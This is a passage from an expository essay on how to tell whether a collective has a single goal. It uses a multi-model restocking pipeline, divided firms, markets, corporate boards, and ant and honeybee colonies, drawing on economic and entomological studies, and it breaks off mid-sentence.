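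Suppose developers had trained all four restocking models together for months, rewarding low spending. The engineer changes $g$ to "restock as fast as possible", but the buyer keeps choosing the cheapest supplier. If the buyer turns to the next cheapest when that supplier closes, while the planner and the shipper rearrange the deliveries to keep the total cost down, the pipeline still has a single goal, and editing $g$ is not enough to change it. The engineer would then be wrong to conclude from the buyer's unchanged choices that the modules don't share a goal.

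## A firm with separately run divisions

The restocking pipeline got its common goal from a line of text. A firm can instead direct its divisions towards one objective without telling them the objective, by charging them for shared resources.

Suppose the warehouse belongs to a company with a grocery division and a garden division, each with its own manager and its own accounts. They share 10 units of storage space. If the grocery division uses $a$ units and the garden division uses $b$, they earn the following amounts, in thousands of pounds a week:

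$$E_A = 20a - a^2 \qquad E_B = 12b - b^2 \qquad a + b = 10$$

The company wants the largest possible total. Headquarters charges both divisions a price $\lambda$ for each unit of space, and each manager asks for the amount that maximises his own division's earnings after the charge:

$$a = 10 - \frac{\lambda}{2} \qquad b = 6 - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

At a price of 6, the grocery manager asks for 7 units and the garden manager for 3, which exactly fills the warehouse. The divisions earn 91 and 27, a total of 118. Neither manager has to know anything about the other division.

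To see that no other split would earn more, rewrite the total using the fact that $a + b = 10$:

$$E_A + E_B = (E_A - 6a) + (E_B - 6b) + 60$$

The grocery manager has already made the first bracket as large as possible, at 49, and the garden manager has done the same for the second, at 9, so the total can't exceed $49 + 9 + 60 = 118$.

Headquarters can find the right price without knowing either formula. It announces a price, adds up the requests, and raises the price by half of any excess over 10 units.

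| Price | Grocery request | Garden request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 4.5 | 7.75 | 3.75 | 11.5 |
| 5.25 | 7.375 | 3.375 | 10.75 |

The gap between the price and 6 halves each time. The general method, dual decomposition, splits a problem with a shared constraint into separate problems linked only by a price on the constraint. Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956) is the classic analysis of what divisions of a firm should charge each other. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing*, Hirshleifer's answer was the market price or, if there isn't one, the supplying division's marginal cost. The same logic applies to storage space in the example. At a price of 6, one more unit of space is worth 6 to either division, so giving it to one costs the company what the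 other could have earned with it.

### When the price fails

The method depends on diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the grocery division has one project, which needs all 10 units and earns 50, and the garden division has one that needs 6 units and earns 36. The company should choose the grocery project. But the grocery manager can pay at most 5 per unit, while the garden manager can pay 6. No price produces the best allocation, because any price low enough for the grocery manager also attracts the garden manager.

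The managers must also take the price as given, which is a strong assumption when there are only two of them. In the original example, the garden manager could ask for space as if his division earned only $8b - b^2$. The price would then settle at 4, with 8 units for groceries and 2 for the garden division. His division's earnings after the charge would rise from 9 to 12, while the company's total would fall from 118 to 116.

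Real firms have further reasons to depart from the rule. Stanford Graduate School of Business notes that Hirshleifer's approach leaves out differences in corporate tax and the limited knowledge of central management. If Ford's taxes are higher in Germany than in Mexico, it might want a low internal price for German engines so more of its profit appears in Mexico. The German managers may object if their bonuses depend on their division's profits.

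### One division gives way to another

Suppose the managers do take the price as given, and demand for garden tools grows. The garden division now earns $16b - b^2$, so its manager asks for $8 - \lambda/2$ units. The price rises to 8, the garden division gets 4 units and the grocery division cuts back to 6. The two divisions now earn 132 in total, compared with 130 under the old split.

The grocery manager's rule, $a = 10 - \lambda/2$, and headquarters' rule for adjusting the price have not changed. If the engineer lists the price as an input, this firm passes the modularity test, just as the actor that looks up its scores did. But the firm also sacrifices the work of one part for the sake of another, which the pair of separately designed control parts never had to do. The grocery division's earnings before the charge fall from 91 to 84 because garden tools have become more profitable.

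The firm looks like strong evidence against the engineer's second premise. It passes the test, adapts to new circumstances, and makes trade-offs between its parts in a way that maximises one total.

### The same numbers in a market

Now suppose the company splits into independent grocery and garden companies. They rent space from a landlord who has 10 units and raises the rent whenever they request more than that. The equations are the same as before. The rent settles at 6, the companies take 7 and 3 units, and together they earn 118. When garden tools become more profitable, the rent rises to 8 and the grocery company gives up a unit.

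Someone who saw only the prices, requests and earnings could not tell one firm from three businesses trading with each other. Yet nobody in the market is trying to raise total earnings, since the two companies want their own profits and the landlord wants rent. Efficient coordination therefore doesn't distinguish a single agent from a market.

If behaving as though it maximised total earnings were enough to give the market a single goal, any group of people who happened to trade efficiently would be an agent, even if they would gladly ruin each other. This standard also overlooks what happens when a part stops cooperating. Headquarters can overrule or replace a garden manager who understates his demand to bring the price down, but no one has the authority to stop an independent garden company from doing the same, even though the total falls by the same amount.

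### Who can refuse

That difference in authority suggests the reallocation test. An investigator changes one part's prospects and checks whether resources move between the parts to raise the total, even if some parts end up worse off. A firm can take space from the grocery division and give it nothing in return, while an independent company can refuse such a transfer.

The test needs care, because a market can also leave people worse off. When the landlord raises the rent from 6 to 8, the grocery company's earnings after rent fall from 49 to 36. It can't refuse the increase, because it never owned the space. To tell the firm from a market, the investigator has to know what each part could have kept by refusing.

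Suppose the grocery company owns its 7 units and the garden company owns its 3. When garden tools become more profitable, moving one unit would cost the grocery company 7 and bring the garden company 9. Any payment between 7 and 9 benefits both, and the grocery company will turn down less than 7.

| Arrangement | Grocery space | Change in grocery earnings after payments |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters moves one unit and pays nothing | from 7 to 6 | −7 |
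| Grocery company sells one unit for 8 | from 7 to 6 | +1 |
| Both companies rent, and the rent rises from 6 to 8 | from 7 to 6 | −13 |

The top two rows start from the same point, and only the firm can impose the loss. The investigator must also check that the total has risen, because a headquarters that moves space to please a favourite also imposes losses.

Some cases are borderline. Two independent companies might freely sign a contract that obliges each to hand over storage space whenever the other can make better use of it. Neither can refuse after signing, so it seems reasonable to say that the two have partly merged, at least where storage is concerned. Conversely, a firm whose division heads can block any transfer they dislike is close to being a market of separate companies that share a name.

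### Planes and plants

Giroud and Mueller (2015), in *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms*, came close to running this test on American manufacturers. They draw the same contrast between authority and trade. A headquarters can take resources from one project and give them to another, but a bank cannot do this with its borrowers.

They used new airline routes, which made one plant a better place to invest without directly affecting the firm's other plants. In 1986, for example, Northwest Airlines began flying directly between Boston and Memphis. A company with its headquarters in Boston and a plant in Memphis could now supervise and advise that plant more easily, which made money spent there more productive. The new route changed nothing for the company's plants in Chicago and New York.

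The study covers 291,358 plant-years between 1977 and 2005. An airline might open a route because the Memphis area is booming, so Giroud and Mueller compared each plant with others in the same area and year whose headquarters were elsewhere. They also separated firms that could raise money easily from those that could not.

In the firms that were short of finance, annual investment rose by \$186,000 at the newly connected plant and fell by \$179,000 at all the other plants combined. The connected plant gained five employees, and the others lost a total of six. Both changes began about a year after the route opened, so a test lasting a few months would have missed them. Headquarters took mainly from plants that were less productive, far away, or outside the firm's main industries. Giroud and Mueller remark that some workers may have lost their jobs because a different plant was doing relatively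 better, rather than because their own was doing badly, and an independent plant would have had no reason to accept such cuts.

In firms with easy access to finance, the connected plant grew and the others lost nothing. This isn't evidence that those firms lack a single goal, because a reallocation test is informative only when the parts compete for something scarce. If the warehouse company could rent any amount of extra space at 6, for example, the garden division would expand from 3 units to 5 when its prospects improved, and the grocery division would keep its 7.

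Some of the evidence that the transfers served the whole firm is weak. The average effect on the other plants is significant only at the 10% level with one measure of financial constraint and not significant with another, though it is clearer for the less productive plants. Firm-wide productivity rose by about 0.2%, which Giroud and Mueller take as a sign that the reallocation was beneficial. They argue that if the managers of the connected plant had simply become better at lobbying for money, productivity would probably not have risen. But the new route was supposed to make that plant more productive, so the firm's average could have risen even if the transfers added nothing. The choice of which plants lost out is better evidence, because a headquarters that wanted the largest total would take from the plants that could do least with the money.

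### Oil companies after the price fall

An older natural experiment had a less clear result. Crude oil prices roughly halved between late 1985 and early 1986, and the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon to Slash Spending; Oil Prices Blamed* (1986) reported that Exxon would reduce its capital and exploration spending from \$10.8 billion to about \$8 billion. The company had cut planned spending in every segment of its business.

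*Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) studied 39 non-oil units belonging to 26 such companies. These units cut investment by 1.46% of sales on average, and they cut it by more than the typical business in their own industries. The decline was concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

The divisions were evidently not independent. It is harder to tell whether they served a common goal, because a fall in the oil price affects a company in two ways. It makes drilling less worthwhile, which is a reason to move money into other businesses, and it leaves the company with less money to move. The storage example shows how these effects can cancel out, if the grocery division stands for oil, the garden division for chemicals, and the 10 units for the company's capital.

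| Change | Price of capital | Oil | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Oil earns $16a - a^2$ | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Capital falls to 8 units | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Both | 6 | 5 | 3 |

A company with a single goal might therefore increase, cut or maintain its investment in chemicals, depending on which effect was larger. Lamont's result fits a single goal only if the loss of cash mattered more than the loss of good drilling projects.

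Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, doubts that it did. Cash flow rose at six of the 26 companies. DuPont's increased by more than \$750 million, yet it cut capital spending by \$309 million. Another seven companies cut investment by far more than their cash flow fell, and one raised its investment. That leaves 12 whose behaviour fits a shortage of cash, and even most of those seem to have had plenty. The group's holdings of cash and securities grew by over 25% in 1986, to \$31.5 billion, and more than half of the companies bought back their own shares.

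These figures make a cash shortage an unlikely explanation for most of the sample. They don't explain why the non-oil units fell behind their industries, since Schnure's main comparison concerns each company's total investment. Perhaps managers whose main business was in trouble became cautious about everything. In that case, the managers' caution linked the divisions, rather than a calculation of where money would do the most good.

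Shin and Stulz (1996), in *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies*, showed a similar link in large firms. Investment by a diversified firm's smallest division depends on the cash flow of its other divisions. But in their 1998 version, as Giroud and Mueller report, the other divisions' investment opportunities made no difference. A firm with a single goal and limited funds should take money from a division when another has a better use for it. Shin and Stulz inferred opportunities from industry-wide stock market values, which are a crude guide to what any one division could do with more money. The airline study has a better measure, so it deserves more weight, but it covers only firms that were almost entirely in manufacturing.

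### One price in every town

Retail chains lose profit by treating their stores too much alike. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, found that American chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores. *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018), a summary of the study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that the chains do this even though incomes and preferences differ widely from place to place, and puts the loss at 7 to 9% of profits. The 2019 version of the study put it at \$16 million a year for the median chain.

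Suppose a chain has two shops. At price $p$, one sells $20 - p$ items and the other sells $12 - p$, and the items cost nothing to supply. With separate prices of 10 and 6, the chain earns $100 + 36 = 136$. The best single price is 8, which earns 128, so charging the same price in both shops loses 8.

If the second town becomes richer and its shop can sell $16 - p$ items, the best single price rises to 9. Customers in the first town now pay more, although nothing about them has changed. With separate prices, the first shop's price would have stayed at 10. The shops in the uniform chain are therefore more closely connected than those in the chain with separate prices, which earns more. An investigator who treated any link between parts as a sign of a common goal would rank the two chains in the wrong order.

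Uniform pricing doesn't settle whether the chains have a single goal. Their average prices differ in roughly the way that profit-maximising chains' prices would, so they seem to pursue profit at the level of the whole chain but neglect it within the chain. DellaVigna and Gentzkow discuss several explanations and note that people in the industry often mention managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image. Uniform pricing serves profit if managers keep it because setting hundreds of prices would cost more than it brought in, or because customers would resent the differences, but not if they keep it out of habit. As with the retargeting test, an investigator has to specify the goal, including any such costs, before looking at the results.

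### Goals that take turns

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition whose members want different things, and they thought it was a mistake to look for a single goal. The sales department wants plenty of stock, the finance department wants little money tied up in it, and the factory wants steady production. The firm sets an acceptable level for each of these and rarely considers how they fit together. When one falls short, managers deal with it, then turn to the next problem when it becomes pressing.

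Suppose the warehouse company aims for at most five complaints a week about empty shelves and at most £50,000 tied up in stock. In spring, stock stands at £70,000, so the managers cut it to £40,000. By autumn there are 12 complaints a week, so they raise it back to £70,000. They chose £40,000 over £70,000 in spring and the reverse in autumn. Demand and costs were the same in both seasons, so no fixed ranking of the two stock levels fits both choices.

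This makes it a problem to run the reallocation test only once. An investigator who arrives in spring would see money move out of stock and into whatever earns most, and she might report that the firm maximises profit. In autumn she would see the money move back into stock. She therefore has to repeat the test at times when different targets are under pressure.

Cyert and March also argued that firms give departments more than they need in good times and take back this slack in hard times. On this reading of Lamont's result, the oil companies may have subsidised their weaker subsidiaries in 1985 because they had slack, and stopped in 1986 because they were forced to choose. Schnure would dispute the premise that the companies were subsidising them. Only five of the 39 units invested more than their pretax income in 1985, compared with 69% of comparable businesses, which is little evidence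 of generous subsidies.

A firm that attends to its goals in turn may still have a common purpose. People also deal with one thing at a time, and a firm that adjusted its targets until the yearly swings disappeared would be slowly moving towards a single ranking of its goals. Cyert and March's description best fits firms in which the swings continue for years and nobody is responsible for reconciling the targets.

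### A board with its own opinions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that some organisations are agents in their own right. According to *Group Agency* (2011), an agent has representations of how things are, motivations that specify how it wants them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A group can meet these conditions if it is organised so that its judgments fit together, though this is harder to achieve than it sounds.

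Suppose the company's three directors are deciding whether to open a second warehouse. They agree that the company should open it if and only if demand will grow and the site is affordable.

| Director | Will demand grow? | Is the site affordable? | Open the warehouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

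Although each director is consistent, the majority inconsistently accepts both reasons for opening the warehouse and rejects the conclusion, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. A procedure will sometimes give an incomplete or inconsistent set of judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of opinions as input, treats all members alike, and settles each question by applying the same rule to the votes on that question alone.

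A group therefore can't always follow the majority on every question and stay consistent. The board could instead vote only on the two reasons and deduce the conclusion. It would then open the warehouse, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group's opinion on a question need not follow from its members' opinions on that question, and that such a group can have a mind of its own in a modest sense.

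The board would also pass the modularity test. If a new director takes Clark's seat, Adams and Baker will still vote by the same rules, provided they vote on the evidence. The procedure for combining votes unites the board, and replacing a director doesn't change that procedure.

Even so, a group can meet List and Pettit's conditions without having a single goal. A board can hold consistent opinions while pursuing growth, local employment and the founder's reputation, without having decided how much of one it would give up for another.

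Lars Moen argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023) that treating groups as agents hides what their members are doing. Members can vote strategically. Baker doesn't want the new warehouse, and he can see that the board will approve it if he votes honestly on the two reasons. If he votes "no" on growing demand, that reason fails by two votes to one, and the warehouse isn't built. The minutes will then record that the board expects no growth, though two of the three directors expect growth. On Moen's view, we can make sense of this only by looking at Baker's aims.

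The example shows that a group's consistent record can be a poor guide to why it acts as it does. It is less clear that the example rules out group agency everywhere. The coarse graph of the actor and the critic remained accurate for most purposes even though a finer description existed, and we can judge the board by the same standard. Suppose someone gives the directors overwhelming evidence that demand will grow. If they vote honestly, the board will change its judgment and act accordingly, and we can predict this correctly by treating it as one agent. If Clark is convinced but now votes strategically too, the board will continue to deny that demand will grow, and we can predict this only by describing the directors individually.

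## Ant and honeybee colonies

An ant colony has no headquarters like a firm's and no agreed procedure like a board's. The queen lays eggs but gives no orders, and each worker responds to whatever she meets nearby. An experimenter can remove or replace any single ant, and the colony still picks a nest, cares for its brood and makes up for lost workers.

### How rock ants choose a nest

Rock ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small cavities, in colonies of around a hundred workers. If a biologist takes the lid off an artificial nest, the colony has to find a new one. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, describe how it does so:

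1. Scouts search the area and inspect the cavities they find.
2. A scout that accepts a cavity goes back and leads another ant to it, a slow process called tandem running.
3. When the number of ants at a site reaches a quorum, they switch to picking up the queen, the brood and the remaining workers and carrying them there.

Earlier explanations had scouts comparing nests, or waiting longer before recruiting to a poor one. Robinson and colleagues asked whether a simpler rule would do. In their model, each ant has a fixed threshold $a$ and accepts a nest of quality $b$ if it seems better than that. She doesn't remember the nests she has rejected. Thresholds vary between ants with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and each judgement includes an error $\varepsilon$, also with a standard deviation of 1. Both follow a bell curve, so the average chance of acceptance is

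$$P(b + \varepsilon > a) = \Phi\left(\frac{b - 5}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.76 for a good nest with $b = 6$ and 0.24 for a poor one with $b = 4$.

Suppose for simplicity that every ant has these average chances. If only the good nest is available, an ant will accept it after 1.3 visits on average, and if only the poor one is available, after 4.2. An observer would think the ants hesitate over poor nests, although the rule has no step for hesitating. If both are available and each visit is equally likely to be to either, 76% of ants will settle on the good nest. A majority of 11 such ants will settle on it about 97% of the time.

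Real colonies can also choose well when no ant can compare the options. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, attached a radio tag to every worker in six colonies and fitted automatic doors to two new nests, one good and one poor. Once an ant had entered one nest, the door of the other stayed shut for her until the colony reached a quorum. Each colony also moved once without this restriction. The median time until carrying began was 38 minutes with or without it. When the nests were far apart, all three colonies tested chose the good one both times. When the nests were close together, most colonies split between them, with or without the restriction. Six colonies are too few to rule out a small effect, but a colony evidently doesn't need individual ants to compare nests in order to choose well.

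The doors changed the ants' inputs but not their rules. Ants that had visited the poor nest and then found the good one closed to them made 4.3 further visits on average, compared with 2.3 for ants that could go in. Both numbers are what we would expect from the rule "keep searching until a nest passes your threshold". The thresholds also seem fairly stable. Of 38 ants with full records, six switched between nests, or tried to, in both of their colony's moves, compared with about three expected by chance.

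The model is probably too simple for a lone ant. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) found that lone ants took longer to choose between two nests than to accept a single one. An ant without memory should usually decide faster with two nests available, as whole colonies did. But memory is compatible with modularity, because a remembered nest is just another input.

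If one scout were replaced with a fussier one, the others would meet fewer nestmates at the sites she rejected, and the colony might reach its quorum later. In the model, the replacement would not change the other scouts' thresholds or their rule, "carry if enough ants are here, otherwise lead tandem runs". On this account, the colony passes the modularity test.

### How a honeybee swarm breaks a tie

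When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, and the swarm hangs from a branch while scouts look for a home. A returning scout may perform a waggle dance, which indicates the direction and distance of the site she has found. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) cites a study in which 33 of 41 scouts danced after visiting a good site and 18 of 37 danced after visiting a poor one. The dances for the good site were also stronger. Other scouts follow the dances, inspect the site and may dance for it themselves.

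This works less well when two sites are equally good. In 2012, Thomas Seeley and colleagues gave swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. Some scouts butted dancing bees while making a short buzz. This stop signal makes a dancer more likely to stop dancing, and the scouts gave it mostly to bees advertising the other box.

A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why this helps. Let $A$ and $B$ be the shares of scouts committed to each box and $U$ the share not committed to either:

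$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \gamma U - \alpha A + \rho A U - \sigma A B$$

The terms represent discovery, loss of interest, recruitment by dancing, and stop signals. The equation for $B$ is the same with the letters exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{d(A - B)}{dt} = (\rho U - \alpha)(A - B)$$

A small lead therefore grows only if $U$ is greater than $\alpha/\rho$. If $\gamma = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\rho = 1$, more than 20% of the scouts have to be uncommitted for the lead to grow.

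| Stop signals | Balanced state | Effect on a small lead | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\sigma = 0$) | 42% for each box, 16% uncommitted | shrinks | deadlock |
| Present ($\sigma = 2$) | 25% for each box, 50% uncommitted | grows | 79% for one box, 1% for the other, 20% uncommitted |

Each side loses scouts to stop signals at the same rate, so the signals cancel out of the equation for one side's lead over the other. The stop signals break the tie by releasing scouts, whom the side with more dancers can then recruit.

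A bee that stops dancing after several head butts is responding to a different input with the same rule as before. Robinson and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers removed every honeybee scout that had visited both of two equal boxes, about 18% of the total. The swarms still chose a box without delay.

### Taking workers away

When an agent was missing from a language-model pipeline, the other agents sometimes compensated. Ants allow a more controlled test of this, because the experimenter can put the missing workers back and see whether the change reverses.

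Ants of the genus *Pheidole* have two kinds of worker. The small minors do most of the work, including brood care, and the large-headed majors normally do much less. In *The relation between caste ratios and division of labor*, the entomologist Edward O. Wilson (1984) removed minors from colonies until they no longer outnumbered the majors. Within about an hour, the majors were doing many of the minors' jobs.

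In the ant species *Pheidole pubiventris*, majors tend the brood when few minors are around. Wilson (1985), in *Between-caste aversion as a basis for division of labor*, found that majors turn away when they meet minors near the brood. They turn away less from other majors, and they don't avoid minors elsewhere in the nest. When Wilson put the minors back, the majors' attention to the brood fell to its ordinary low level. A simpler explanation than the majors adopting a new rule is that they follow the same one throughout. It appears to be "tend the brood unless minors are in the way", which resembles the rule for the bacterial genes that work unless a repressor blocks them.

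So the colony can compensate for lost minors and still pass the modularity test. It is harder to judge how completely it compensates. Observers measured the majors' versatility partly by counting the different acts they performed, and a busier ant will appear more versatile because there are more actions to record. An act that makes up one in 200 of an ant's actions has a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 actions and a 99% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. The majors' extra work also doesn't establish that the brood did as well as before, which would require comparing how many larvae survived.

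In red harvester ant colonies, separate groups of workers forage, patrol the area and maintain the nest. In experiments published in 1986 and 1987, Deborah Gordon interfered with one group at a time. When she scattered toothpicks near the entrance, more maintenance workers came out to clear them away and fewer foragers went out, although the toothpicks didn't block their trails. Other disturbances also changed the numbers in groups she had left alone.

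Gordon's later work with marked ants suggested that the extra maintenance workers clearing toothpicks came from inside the nest, while the foragers stayed in and did little rather than switching to maintenance.

The counts don't show whether the foragers' rule had changed, since the number of ants outside depends on the foragers' encounters as well as their rule. Michael Greene and Gordon got better evidence by keeping patrollers from returning to the nest and dropping in glass beads coated with the patrollers' scent. Foragers came out in response. This suggests that a forager follows a fixed rule about whom she meets and how often, and that a disturbance elsewhere in the colony changes her encounters. It also weakens the case for a common goal, because a change in traffic at the entrance might be enough to reduce the number of foragers going out. To test whether the reduction serves the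 colony, researchers would have to find out whether the colony does worse if the usual number go out anyway.

In honeybee colonies, the workers themselves change. Workers normally nurse the brood when young and start foraging at about three weeks old. If a colony loses its foragers, some nurses start foraging much earlier, and their hormone levels change as they do. An investigator who tested the same bees with the same inputs a week later would probably find them following different rules, so this colony would fail the modularity test, even though it compensates for its losses much as the *Pheidole* colony does. Whether a colony passes depends on how its workers adjust and how long the investigator waits before retesting.

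### Offering a colony a choice

A system with a single goal should have a stable ranking of its options. The choice-consistency test checks whether the whole system's choices from different sets of options fit one ranking. A standard version adds a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. Suppose a shopper can't decide between a light laptop and a powerful one. If the shop adds a third that is as heavy as the powerful one but slower, she may start to prefer the powerful one, even though neither original laptop has changed.

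Edwards and Pratt (2009) tested whether decoys would change how rock ant colonies chose between two nests, in an experiment described in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. The ants like dark nests and small entrances, and one nest was darker while the other had a smaller entrance. The 26 colonies split about equally between the two, and decoys had no effect. With 26 colonies, the margin of error on an even split is about 19 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

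Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and whole colonies the same choice between nests. The isolated ants changed their preference depending on which decoy they had experienced, but the colonies didn't. One likely reason is that most ants in a colony visit only one or two nests, so few of them see both the decoy and the nest it is meant to make look better.

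Yamamoto and Hasegawa's experiment shows how a stable ranking can arise from workers that only accept or reject. They offered drops of sugar solution to 336 workers of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* and repeated this three times. Of these, 307 responded the same way each time.

| Type of worker | Drinks 3.5% solution | Drinks 4.0% solution | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Yes | Yes | 104 |
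| Middle threshold | No | Yes | 119 |
| High threshold | No | No | 84 |

If all 307 workers tasted both solutions, 104 would accept the weaker one and 223 the stronger. Yamamoto and Hasegawa then offered each of the six colonies both solutions at once, and more workers drank the stronger one in every colony. The preference came from the workers with middle thresholds, as expected from the table.

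The number of ants that accept an option works like its score. If every ant judges each option without regard to the others, and equally many ants visit each, adding a third option can't change the scores of the first two. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* (Hasegawa, Mizumoto and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this in a simulation. Groups chose two equally good options 4,686 and 4,702 times without a decoy, and 4,135 and 4,069 times with one. When a decoy was added, single units that picked at random among the options they found acceptable shifted from an even split to 46% against 54%. These units moved away from the option that the decoy resembled, whereas real ants move towards it, so the simulation explains the colonies' stability better than it explains the lone ants' mistakes.

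Two solutions are too few to test a ranking, because any preference between two options fits some ranking. Even six pairs can be too few. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (Chan, Weinberg and colleagues, 2026), ten colonies faced six choices between nests that differed in brightness, height and entrance width. Whenever brightness differed, the colonies almost always chose the darker nest. When only height differed, they tended to prefer the shorter nest, contrary to earlier findings. When the choice was between a tall nest with a wide entrance and a short nest with a narrow entrance, only half of the colonies moved, and all of those chose the short nest.

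These results fit a simple ranking in which darkness comes first and floor space second. The researchers had given the short nests twice the floor area of the tall ones to keep the volume constant, and they suggest that the ants may have valued the space. However, the experiment couldn't have exposed inconsistent preferences, because its six pairs involved seven kinds of nest and never formed a loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Without a loop, any choices the ants made within the pairs would fit some ranking.

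*Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* (Sulis and Khan, 2023) reports circular preferences in simulated rock-ant colonies. Testing real colonies on loops of three or more nests would show whether they share this flaw.

### When an extra option changes the outcome

The argument that acceptances work like a score assumes that ants judge independently. Recruitment breaks this assumption, because an ant is more likely to visit a site that already has supporters. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) argues that when such feedback is strong, a group's preferences will depend on the number of options, even if no member compares the options.

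Take $n$ equally good sites, with $x_i$ workers committed to site $i$. New workers commit at a total rate $\varphi$, and each committed worker leaves at a rate $\nu$. With the kind of feedback that Nicolis and colleagues study,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \varphi\,\frac{(k + x_i)^2}{\sum_j (k + x_j)^2} - \nu x_i$$

Here $k$ determines how many supporters a site needs before they make much difference. If the workers divide evenly, each site has $\varphi/(n\nu)$ workers. A small lead grows if this number is greater than $k$ and shrinks if it is smaller. Suppose $k = 10$ and $\varphi/\nu = 25$, so 25 workers are committed in total.

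| Number of sites | Workers per site if evenly divided | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 20 at one site, 5 at the other |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.3 at each site |

If one site were slightly better, it would usually attract the 20 workers when there were two sites, but only slightly more than a third of them when there were three. The workers would follow the same rule in both cases, but an investigator who counted them would report that a strong preference had nearly vanished when she added a third site.

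This doesn't happen if feedback is weak. When the equation has first powers instead of squares, a lead always shrinks, however many workers there are. Nicolis and colleagues suggest that tandem running is close to this case, which would explain why extra options don't disturb rock ants. Slime moulds have much stronger feedback, and their preferences do change when researchers add options.

Inconsistent choices are weak evidence against a single goal. Feedback helps a group agree quickly, but a method that works well with the usual number of options may fail with an unusual number. Decoy options sway people too, and a shopper swayed by one still has a goal in buying a laptop. Consistent choices don't prove a goal either, since a kitchen scale ranks objects consistently by weight and has no goal. Consistency is better evidence when the ranking also benefits the colony, as a preference for dark,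 enclosed nests probably does.

### Sons, sisters and nephews

The members of a colony have nearly the same interests when choosing a nest, because a bad nest endangers all of them. Their interests diverge over which offspring to raise. Male ants and bees develop from unfertilised eggs and have no father, so a male passes all his genes to every daughter. If the queen has mated once, her daughters are related to each other by 3/4 but to their brothers by only 1/4. The queen is related by 1/2 to both her sons and her daughters.

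Suppose a population raises $F$ young queens and $M$ males, which cost the same to raise. Every new colony has one mother and one father, so the average young queen has a share $1/F$ in the next generation and the average male a share $1/M$. Weighting these by relatedness, workers do equally well from both sexes when

$$\frac{3/4}{F} = \frac{1/4}{M}$$

which means three young queens for every male. For the queen, both weights are 1/2, so she does best with equal numbers.

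Luc Passera and colleagues (2001) investigated whether the mother queen or the workers control the sex ratio in the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, in which most colonies specialise in raising either males or young queens. They swapped the mother queens between the two kinds of colony. Within weeks, each colony was raising mainly the sex that its new queen's old colony had raised. Each colony still had the same workers, so the queens must have been controlling the ratio, apparently through the proportion of unfertilised eggs they laid.

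The workers' rule may not have changed. If they raise the eggs they are given, a new queen changes only their input, and the colony again passes the modularity test. The experiment shows who has control, but not that anyone's interests conflict, because swapping queens could have had the same effect if the workers had agreed with the queen.

The wood ant *Formica exsecta* provides clearer evidence of conflict. Liselotte Sundström and colleagues reported in 1996 that colonies whose queen had mated once raised mostly females, while those whose queen had mated several times raised mostly males, although the queens laid similar proportions of male eggs. Workers kill many of their brothers when the queen has mated once. When she has had several mates, many workers are only half-sisters, so they have less to gain from favouring females. Workers killing their queen's sons is the sort of internal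 opposition that Okasha's unity of purpose excludes.

Workers also conflict with each other. In many species they can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If the queen has mated with $k$ males who fathered equal numbers of workers, a worker is related to another worker's son by $1/8 + 1/(4k)$ on average.

| Queen's mates | Own son | Another worker's son | Queen's son |
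|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A worker always does best by raising her own son. If the queen has more than two mates, the worker should also prefer the queen's sons to those of other workers. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed that honeybee workers eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay but spare many more of the queen's, a behavior called worker policing. Only about one in a thousand adult males in a normal honeybee colony is a worker's son.

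Some workers in a colony try to reproduce, and other workers stop them. The males alone would not reveal this conflict and would suggest a colony united behind its queen. Policing by workers makes the colony behave more like a single agent, much as a company does when its headquarters overrules a manager. But this unity depends on continued enforcement, so the conflict would return if an investigator removed the means of enforcement.

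### When a group maximises one quantity

Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen (2009) worked out when biologists can treat a group as an agent that maximises its own fitness. Their argument builds on a standard way of dividing the effect of natural selection into two parts. For groups of equal size, and leaving aside changes in a trait between parent and offspring, the average value of a trait $z$ changes by

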